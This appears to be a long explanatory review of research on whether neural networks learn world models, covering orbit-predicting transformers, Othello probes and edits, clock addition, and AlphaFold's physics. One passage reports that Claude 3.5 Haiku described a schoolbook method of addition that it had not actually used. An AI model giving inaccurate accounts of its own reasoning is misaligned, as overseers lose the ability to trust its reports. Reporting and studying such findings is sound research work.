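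On new solar systems, the network's forecasts accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). A high R² is easy to reach here because planets usually move little between observations. The errors that Vafa and colleagues report imply that a baseline that repeats each planet's last position would have an R² above 0.998. Squared error is a better measure of the network's skill. It was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

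The inductive bias probe used 100 copies of the network, each fine-tuned on 100 examples of a different simple function of the Newtonian state. That state consists of the masses of a planet and its star, and their relative position and velocity. The copies often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in very similar states.

They then asked for a specific quantity, the gravitational force on the planet. First they fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our own solar system, with the correct force given at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. Symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, then looked for the law behind the predictions. They ran it on five random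 samples and got five different formulas, where m₁ is the mass of the planet, m₂ that of the star and r the distance between them:

| Sample | The force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

For comparison, an "oracle" with access to the true states made each prediction from the two most similar labelled cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

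Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it followed a different made-up law for each sample. But all the predictions came from one fine-tuned network, and the five samples were random draws from the same test set. The formulas also look like the results of failed searches. The planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if m₁ is in solar masses, the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet at every distance. More likely, the predictions followed no simple formula, and the search returned a different arbitrary one for each sample.

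### Was the force in the data?

The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its path. A planet ten times as heavy is pulled ten times as hard but is also ten times as hard to deflect, so the two effects cancel. The planet's mass m affects the orbital period only through its sum with the star's mass, M + m. In the simulations, the star had between 0.5 and 5 solar masses and each planet had at most 0.001. Even if the simulator included m in the period, the heaviest planet around the lightest star would complete its orbit only 0.1% sooner than a massless planet. That difference would be indistinguishable from the effect of a slightly heavier star. The simulation also omitted the planets' pull on one another, and Vafa and colleagues describe the star's movement as negligible.

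The orbits therefore lacked some of the information needed to predict force strength. The gap was large because the planets' masses varied by a factor of up to 10,000. The fine-tuning data included two labelled points from each test system, which would have revealed the missing information, but the network could have used them only by memorising which system they came from. The oracle's success shows that the search for formulas works, but the oracle was given the masses, which the transformer could not have worked out from the orbits.

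Missing masses do not explain every failure. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses. The network then had to work out only the direction of the Sun and how the force varied with distance, both of which follow from the positions.

They also trained a network on 10 million pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, recorded relative to their common centre of mass. In this case, the masses can be worked out from the paths. If one body stays three times as far from the centre as the other, it has a third of the other's mass, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. Rounding to bins would make these figures less precise for wide, slow orbits, but it would not make them unrecoverable in every case. The network did about as badly as before, and the search for a law returned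 m₁/e^r.

### Tokens, noise and context

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design and changed three things, starting with the tokens. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These are random before training, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than bins at opposite edges of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

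The original network had learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the coordinates from its lists, R² was about 0.86. They argue that without a good map of space a network can't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on distance. In small experiments with waves instead of orbits, doubling the number of bins made the probe miss about 2.5 times as much of the variation, while doubling the training data made it miss about 55% less.

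Rounding also hides the force. Each bin was about 0.014 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In a week, gravity bends the Earth's path by about the same amount, and Jupiter's by about a twenty-seventh of it. A few consecutive weekly positions would therefore usually not be enough for a network to infer how hard the star was pulling on a distant planet.

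Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the tokens with exact coordinates. Small errors then built up as the network made forecasts from its own earlier forecasts, and some planets fell into the sun or flew off. To correct this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using exact coordinates made better forecasts than those using tokens.

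Their third change was to the context, the number of past positions that the network can see. Newton's laws need only two, provided the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path towards the star. The acceleration a(t) is the force per unit of mass, so the planet's mass cancels. In these simulations every star had the same mass, with GM = 1. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 and a time step of 0.2, the last term has magnitude 0.04.

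Liu and colleagues trained networks with different contexts and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity. One was the force, and the other was a set of numbers that describe the size, shape and orientation of the planet's ellipse. The approximate R² values were:

| Positions in the context | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the network with the short context Newtonian and the one with the long context Keplerian. The Keplerian network made better forecasts. If the two positions in a short context are each wrong by 0.001, the implied speed over a time step of 0.2 is wrong by about 0.007, and the forecast drifts further off at every step. The Keplerian network fits an ellipse to 100 positions, which averages out most of the noise. A researcher who chose between the networks by their error on held-out orbits would therefore reject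 the one that represents the force more accurately.

The case for calling the other network Newtonian is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the equation above gives

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²,

so anyone who has the last two positions and an accurate forecast of the next can get the two components of the acceleration by adding and subtracting. A linear probe can do the same with a network's internal activity. When a network sees only two positions and forecasts well, a readable force is close to a by-product of the accuracy. It doesn't show that the network computes the force first and then uses it to make the forecast.

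A context of two positions is enough only because all the stars have the same mass. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction but not its acceleration, which is needed to tell a heavy star from a light one. In the solar systems of the 2025 study, where one star could be ten times as heavy as another, a network would need at least three positions. Still, a short context is a much weaker built-in assumption than those of earlier methods, such as a graph network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation with his laws of motion already built in.

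### Does fine-tuning damage what it tests?

In a second reply to the 2025 study, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies in the test rather than the network. Fine-tuning changes the network's parameters, so it may erase the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network with its parameters frozen. On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training conditions, the correlation between the probe's readings and the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe applied directly to the positions, so some of the probe's accuracy came from the network's own computation. After full fine-tuning, the correlation between the network's predictions and the true force was 0.05.

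Internò and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, the planet's speed and its distance from the star were harder to read from the units that had changed most, while mass was as easy to read as before. The original training covered stars of many masses, but every star in the fine-tuning data had the mass of the Sun. The researchers suggest that this narrow data pushed the network towards shortcuts.

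Fine-tuning can also hide a network's failure to learn the physics. None of the networks that Internò and colleagues tested made good forecasts in a simulation of exploding stars. A linear probe for the energy of the gas was wrong by about 140% on average, as one would expect if the networks had not learned the physics. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently because it taught the network to estimate the energy.

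These results weaken the conclusion that the original network had learned nothing about force, but they don't show that it had learned Newton's law. The probe's average error on the orbits was still about 25%, and for Venus the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Internò and colleagues searched for a formula to fit the probe's readings and found 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on the distance and the star's mass. Newton's law instead multiplies 1/r² by the masses.

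A probe on a frozen network shows whether information about the force is present, while the inductive bias probe shows whether the network uses the Newtonian state when it learns something new, so a network could pass the first test and fail the second. The second result matters more to a scientist who plans to fine-tune a network for new problems with a little data, even if fine-tuning is what caused the network to fail.

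In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a similar transformer to predict each planet's next position and also report its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The extra task improved the forecasts, even though the part of the network that reported angular momentum was not used to make them. But Christou and colleagues warn that reading a physical quantity more accurately does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

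### Is an ellipse the wrong mechanism?

Liu and colleagues treat the Keplerian network as a curve fitter that has missed the governing law, but a network that represents ellipses has found a true regularity at a higher level than the force. Newton's law makes a lone planet's orbit an exact ellipse, and the size of the ellipse fixes the planet's energy per unit of mass, which is −GM/2a, where a is now half the ellipse's longest diameter. Many good explanations leave out the lower level, as the account of spreading ink leaves out the shapes of molecules.

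The ellipse describes the planet's whole path but not the force that keeps the planet on it. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at a speed of 1, with GM = 1, and a collision suddenly makes it 10% faster. Its new orbit is an ellipse that reaches a distance of about 1.53, and each circuit takes about 9.0 units of time instead of 6.3. A network that works from the last two positions has enough information to predict the new orbit once both positions come from after the collision. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions, at intervals of 0.2, would still be using some positions from before the collision for the next 20 units of time, or more than two circuits. Both kinds of orbit occur in the training data, so an unfamiliar orbit would not explain the second network's errors.

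Researchers could run this test without looking inside the network. It would show which changes make the network's description fail, which is more useful than asking in the abstract whether an ellipse is a mechanism. An ellipse correctly describes the orbit of an undisturbed planet and gives better forecasts, but it fails in a predictable way when planets collide or attract one another strongly.

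Neither network would predict the orbit correctly if the star became heavier. If the star's mass doubled while the planet was on a circular orbit, the planet would fall to a third of its original distance before moving back out. The Keplerian network would at first keep predicting a circle. The Newtonian network would keep using GM = 1, because it has no input for the star's mass and the change can't be inferred from two positions. An engineer might be able to correct the Newtonian network by finding and changing that constant, if the network stores one, but the Keplerian network has no obvious constant to change.

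### Do large language models fail in the same way?

These studies trained networks only on coordinates or moves. Large language models are also trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law of gravitation on request, so a small network's failure to find the law is weak evidence about whether a language model has learned it. A more relevant test for a language model is whether it uses the law when the prompt doesn't mention gravity.

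Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model the path of one planet around a sun at the origin, as 450 pairs of coordinates. For ten of the points they also gave the strength of the force, labeled only as an "outcome". The model had to fill in the outcomes for the remaining points. They repeated this for five solar systems.

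The masses caused no difficulty here, because the missing constant can be calculated from the ten known values. In Vafa and colleagues' printed example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance from the sun is about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. Another labelled point gives the same product. At the last point, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the outcome should be 0.0212/657, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' answers were still poor, and symbolic regression did not find Newton's law in them.

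The models certainly had the formula in memory, but that did not ensure that they applied it to unlabelled numbers. The evidence is limited, though, because the test covered only five solar systems and asked the question in only one way, and newer models have since replaced all three. A model that can write and run programs might also solve the problem by trying out formulas. That would show that the model can find laws, but not that learning to predict text had led it to represent planetary motion in terms of force.

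Large models trained on images provide a little more evidence. *NewtPhys* (2026) froze the parameters of ten of them and trained small decoders to predict the forces at each point of a scene. Among the models trained with labelled examples, one that had learned to estimate depth did better than others with a similar design. Stable Diffusion did worse than the best of the other models, even though it generates realistic pictures. What a model learned about forces seems to have depended on its training task.

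The small studies are more useful for showing how to test large models than for predicting how those models will perform. Researchers can try detours, random labels and a sudden push to a planet on a model of any size, at least if they can fine-tune it or give it examples in a prompt. The main obstacle with language models is that they may recognise the problem. An experimenter could get round this by simulating planets under an invented law, such as a force that falls off as 1/r^2.5. The orbits would then no longer be closed ellipses, and a model that relied on what it had read about Kepler or Newton would make errors that the experimenter could calculate in advance.

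## Can looking inside a network settle the question?

Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, so tests of their answers may not show what either has learned. Researchers can also look for evidence inside a network. They can record every number it computes while making a forecast, change any of those numbers, and see how the output changes. This gives them far more control than a biologist has over a living cell. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

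### Probes and edits

Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, h, which is its internal activity. To find out whether h contains some piece of information, such as whether a square on a board is empty, researchers often use a linear probe. For each possible answer c, the probe computes a score

s = w_c · h,

which means that it multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. The answer with the highest score wins. Researchers fit the weights on examples where they know the right answer, then test the probe on new ones. A non-linear probe is a small neural network that does the same job and can carry out more complicated calculations.

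A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. Suppose that a network's last step is

forecast = 2u₁ + 0u₂,

where u₁ holds the humidity and u₂ the temperature. A probe would read the temperature perfectly from u₂, although it makes no difference to the forecast. A powerful probe may also do some of the work itself. The moves of a board game determine the position, so a probe that received only the list of moves could in principle learn the rules and reconstruct the board.

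Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing h so that the probe gives a different result, letting the network continue from there, and checking whether its output changes as it should. Such an edit is an intervention in Woodward's sense, applied to a part of the network. Changing u₂ would not change the forecast, so a researcher would correctly conclude that the network does not use temperature.

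### A network trained on lists of moves

The best-known use of both methods concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out what is on the board from the list of moves requires working out what each move did.

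In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it only the names of the squares in the order they were played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They also trained a network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02% on sequences it had not seen, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

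They then used a non-linear probe to read whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer it was wrong 1.7% of the time, while the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25% of the time on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. The comparison with an untrained network only partly addresses this concern, because training may have put the list of moves into a form that is easier for a probe to use.

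The edits provided stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average was 0.06. Statistics about familiar positions would have been little help on those boards.

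*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the finding with a crow that calls out Othello moves, nearly all legal, and has a grid of seeds that matches the board. The edits correspond to moving a seed, after which the crow's next call suits the new arrangement.

Li and colleagues had to make the same change in five successive layers to get the full effect, because later layers also use information that the first edit did not change. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore distinguishes reading a world model, which may need only one layer, from controlling it, which may need several.

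### Mine and yours

Linear probes had errors above 20% at every layer in this first study, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in an essentially non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels, which marked discs as black or white. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

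Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's. Let t be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

A linear probe can add quantities but cannot multiply them, so it can fail to read the colour even when m and t are both stored in the simplest possible way. With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%, which suggests that a probe may fail because it was trained to predict the wrong quantity. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single list of numbers to the activity at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position.

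The result has held up well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested it on several language models with new probing methods. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) describe it as robust across architectures and training set-ups. They trained networks on pairs of games that use the same board but different rules. In one variant, a move changes the colour of only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same sequence of moves can lead to a different position. When they edited a network's internal representation of the board in one game, a probe trained on the other game worked nearly as well as one trained on the same game.

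They also gave the squares of ordinary Othello new names and trained a network on both versions. The directions that encoded the two boards inside the network had a similarity of only 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. A rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure raised it to only 0.68 for shuffled directions. The network had evidently learned one arrangement of the board for both sets of names.

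### From the board to the rules

The board is only part of the mechanism that produces a game of Othello. The other part is the rule for how each move changes the board. This network could not apply that rule one move at a time because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take about 60 layers, one for each move. The network has only eight, so it must compute the position some other way.

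*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that Jennifer Lin and colleagues found in 2024. One unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is reasonable because a move to A4 often traps the discs next to it. But the rule does not depend on what is on D4. If D4 is empty, marking it as the opponent's is a mistake that other units have to correct. Lin and colleagues called the network's method a bag of heuristics, meaning a collection of local rules that are often but not always right.

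Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they looked for a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board that would predict its activity. In one later layer, these questions accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units. They then switched off the units associated with one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules are therefore real causes of the output, but in most positions the network must have other ways of reaching the same prediction.

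Nanda and colleagues had seen signs of this too. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are left, simpler cues may be enough, such as whether an empty square has discs around it. But editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, so the network was still using that representation.

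The network uses hundreds of separate rules for what is really one principle, so its account of Othello is badly organised. Keeping several inconsistent boards would be a worse fault. When researchers change one square in the network's internal board, the whole set of predicted moves usually changes to fit, which suggests that the separate rules draw on the same board. The network seems to represent the state of the game well but only approximate the process that updates it.

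Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) re-examined the network in *From States to Dynamics*, looking for the rules of the game rather than the state of the board. The network's total probability for illegal moves stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% near the end. Its top prediction can still be legal almost every time, because that 7.1% is spread across the illegal moves. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones, and illegal moves onto an occupied square from those that trap nothing. These probe results show only that the information is present, because Cao and colleagues have not yet tested them with edits.

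The training data also matter. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Vafa's team about networks trained on championship games instead of random ones. These networks would allow a move after one sequence but reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of their moves with other legal ones made most of their games invalid. The result was similar for routes through Manhattan, where networks trained on random journeys learned a more robust map than those trained on the shortest routes.

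### Wrong boards with the right moves

The inductive bias probe, which tests how a network learns something new, gives a less favourable picture of what Othello training achieves. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers to predict random labels for Othello positions and reported these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Transformer | Same-state score | Different-state score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
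| Trained on Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 |

If training had led the network to organise new learning around the board, both scores should have gone up. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the trained networks group boards by their legal moves instead. To check this, they fine-tuned another type of network, Mamba, to reproduce the board. These networks often got the board wrong, but the wrong boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones.

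This can easily happen in Othello. Suppose Black is to move, and a row begins with an empty square, two white discs and a black one. Black can play on the empty square, because that traps both white discs. If the network wrongly records the second white disc as black, the move is still legal on the recorded board, because it traps the first. The mistake doesn't affect the prediction unless the same disc matters along another line. A transformer also receives the full list of moves at every step, so it can leave a detail of the board unresolved until a later move depends on it.

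But grouping by legal moves cannot be the main reason for the transformer's low different-state score. The score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for the other pairs. The overall score was 0.624, which implies that boards with the same legal moves made up less than about 1% of the pairs. The test covered only sequences from the first ten moves of a game, and its scores depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's different-state score rose to 0.853 and its same-state score fell to 0.578.

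Incorrect boards also contradict the success of linear probes less than they seem to. If a probe is 99.6% accurate per square and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all 64 squares right is 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%, so nearly a quarter of boards would contain a mistake. Training on games also did help with questions about the board that had real answers, such as which player has more discs along the edge. The best reading of all these results is that the network has a usable representation of the board, accurate where accuracy affects the next move, but does not automatically use it when learning a new task from a few examples.

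### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the complete method that a simpler network had learned. They trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. They gave the network 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised these but got most of the others wrong, and it needed thousands more rounds of training before it could do them all.

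By then, the network was turning each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and storing the angle's sine and cosine. It combined the two angles in effect by using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Each possible answer c then received a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is 1 if c is correct and lower otherwise.

With only one value of k, wrong answers can score almost as high as the correct one. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the correct answer to 8 + 7, which is 3, scores 1, and its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. With k = 5, the neighbours score −0.87, so adding the two sets of scores brings their total to 0. The correct answer then totals 2, and its closest rivals, 1 and 5, total 1. The network trained on 113 hours used five values of k. When Nanda, Chan and colleagues removed the component for any one of these values from the network's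 output, it performed worse, but removing other components did no harm.

This explanation covers every step from the input to the answer, which a probe cannot do, but it describes only one network. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks with the same accuracy can use a different method. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the midpoint between the two being added. For example, 7 and 8 add up to 3 on the clock, as do 12 and 3. The first pair's midpoint lies in the direction of 7:30 and the second's in the opposite direction, 1:30, so both are on the same line through the centre. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 3 are also on that line, so the line gives the answer.

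The midpoint method has a weakness that the other lacks. The numbers 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. In general, this method multiplies the score for each answer by

|cos(πk(a − b)/n)|,

where n is the number of hours, so the signal fades as the two angles approach opposite sides of the circle. Other values of k then have to supply the answer. Zhong and colleagues could tell the methods apart by checking whether the strength of the scores depended on the distance between the numbers. Small changes to a network's design or starting point could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks used both at once.

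A probe would find angles in either kind of network, and both kinds would pass a test of their answers. Clock addition is a mathematical function that many processes can carry out, so neither method is the true one. But when a particular process in nature produces the data, a network may use a method that differs from that process and is just as accurate.

### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic from text. Nikankin and colleagues traced arithmetic in several of these models to units that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. For a subtraction with the answer 158, one unit might favour answers between 150 and 180 and another might favour answers ending in 8. No single unit solves the problem, but the correct answer gets the most support overall. Switching off the units for one pattern reduced accuracy most on problems that fitted that pattern. Freeborn cites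 these findings in support of his fractured understanding hypothesis.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the total while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. The part that handles the last digit was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from the volume number, which implicitly requires the same addition.

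When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. They found no sign that it had calculated the sum that way. The model had learned to add and had separately learned how people explain addition. Its account is therefore poor evidence of its method, which is a good reason to examine the calculation directly. But current tools often fail to give a clear answer. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

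### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an even clearer example by comparing networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole image. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly picked the images they liked and the software made small random changes to the networks behind them. The researchers then trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce those images almost exactly.

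Researchers changed one weight at a time to see how each network was organised. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. Changing weights in the conventionally trained network tended to distort the image in ways that did not correspond to the skull's parts.

Suppose two networks produce identical pictures of a face that is symmetrical about the line x = 0. One calculates x² first and uses only that to place the eyes, so any later change moves both. The other fits each eye separately, duplicating what the first represents once, so changing a weight can move one eye and leave the other where it was.

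No held-out test could distinguish these networks, because they produce the same output for every possible input. The difference appears only when someone changes a network or trains it further. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have similar defects, which could make it harder for them to generalise or learn new things. That remains a hypothesis, since their evidence comes from a few images, and people looking for recognisable objects guided the development of the Picbreeder networks.

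### Knowing what to look for

Most interpretation methods require researchers to start with a hypothesis about what the network has learned. A probe needs labels, and an edit needs a prediction about what should change. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test also requires researchers to specify a world model in advance. The researchers who studied Othello began with the wrong labels even though they knew the game's rules. Choosing a hypothesis is harder for a cell, because nobody has a complete list of the quantities that matter.

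The form of a probe also affects what it finds. Linear probes describe the Othello board with 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) used a probe that represents squares and states separately and then combines them. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. They could also use it to edit the network's representation of the board and to recover the 192 directions. Earlier researchers had found a real pattern but missed the structure connecting the directions because their probes could not represent it.

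Some methods are designed to avoid the need for labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item will correspond to something recognisable, though a person still has to recognise it. In 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board. Cao and colleagues found that results vary with the type of autoencoder. They tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the internal activity shifts between one move and the next. This measure ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time when they used the activity directly, and about 75% of the time with the best of eight autoencoders.

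### The model and the world

Posner and colleagues make the more basic objection that interpretability research interprets the model and not the world. They add that ordinary training does little to make a network organise what it learns around real mechanisms, so there may be no such structure inside it.

The objection is correct but affects some conclusions more than others. Looking inside a network can show that it uses a shortcut, because that is a conclusion about the model alone. If researchers removed the trace of a hospital's metal marker from a network's internal activity and the diagnosis of pneumonia changed, they would know that the network relied on the marker, without needing X-rays from another hospital. If they found something that looked like a mechanism, they would also have to show that the real system works that way. For Othello and clock addition, researchers could compare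 the network with rules they already had, but for an unfamiliar system they would need experiments on the system itself.

Even understanding the network completely may not settle the question. In the example where either X causes Y or Y causes X, the network can be a single multiplication by 0.8. Researchers could understand it without a probe, but they still would not know whether changing X changes Y.

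## Have predictors of proteins, weather and cells learned the science?

For Othello, researchers can compare a network with the game's written rules. Proteins, weather and living cells have no such rulebook, but researchers know much of the physics and biology, so they can check whether a network responds to a change as theory or experiment leads them to expect.

### How AlphaFold uses evolution

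A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Parts of the chain attract and repel one another and the surrounding water until the chain settles into a low-energy arrangement. AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the final shape from the amino acid sequence. King notes that a public database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

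AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. Besides the protein's own sequence, it receives an alignment, which lists the sequences of related proteins from many species with matching positions lined up. Suppose that position 20 carries a positive charge and touches position 80, which carries a negative one. If a mutation makes position 20 negative, the two positions repel each other, which weakens the protein unless a second mutation makes position 80 positive. The two positions will therefore tend to change together across thousands of species, which is evidence that they touch. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* explains that AlphaFold 2 also uses the known structures of related proteins, called templates, when there are any.

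The pattern in the alignment is an effect of the protein's shape, so AlphaFold infers a cause from its effect, as one can infer a flagpole's height from its shadow. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov nevertheless argued in 2022 that AlphaFold had learned something like an energy function. They withheld the alignment and supplied candidate shapes for each protein, some nearly right and some badly wrong. AlphaFold tended to give higher confidence scores to shapes closer to the real one. They proposed that AlphaFold uses the alignment to find roughly the right shape and the learned function to refine it.

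If AlphaFold has learned an energy function, it has captured part of the mechanism. But a network could also rank shapes well by learning what natural proteins look like. An energy function should still work on proteins that evolution never produced.

### Removing the binding site

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran a test of this kind on four newer networks, including AlphaFold 3, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. These co-folding models predict the shape of a protein together with a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of their true position, compared with 38% for the best earlier network.

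Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Positively charged amino acids in a pocket of the enzyme hold ATP's negatively charged tail. Masters and colleagues replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost no side chain to hold it. All four networks still put ATP in the pocket. The researchers then used phenylalanine, which is bulky and oily and should fill the pocket completely, but two of the networks still left ATP entirely inside the pocket. Finally, they replaced the amino acids with ones as unlike the originals as possible, and the predictions again put ATP close to its usual place.

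Several of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which an energy function should rule out. A common approximation for the energy of two uncharged atoms at a distance r is

E = 4ε[(σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶],

where ε is the strength of their attraction and σ is the distance at which the energy is zero. At r = 0.8σ the energy is about 43ε, so a small overlap costs far more than the attraction between two atoms can repay.

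Masters and colleagues also simulated the forces on ATP to check their own expectations:

| CDK2 pocket | Simulated probability that ATP is bound |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.61 |
| All glycine | 0.42 |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |

The glycine test is weaker evidence than it first appears, because ATP still touches the protein's backbone and nothing blocks it from entering the pocket. A network that leaves ATP there may be nearly right. The other two tests show clear failures.

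The networks responded to some changes. In another enzyme, one that binds glucose, the researchers added up to five methyl groups to the sugar, making it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the pocket, and Chai-1 moved it out after the first addition. Masters and colleagues say Chai-1 responded as expected, but in their simulation glucose with one added group was still bound 81% of the time, and only the second group dislodged it. When the researchers gave ATP's tail a strong positive charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 pushed the tail partly out of the pocket, while the other two networks hardly reacted.

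A larger test covered 285 complexes. Among AlphaFold 3's more confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly in the unaltered protein, and between 42% and 52% still placed it in that position after Masters and colleagues disrupted the pocket. They did not simulate all these cases, and in some of them the ligand might really have stayed.

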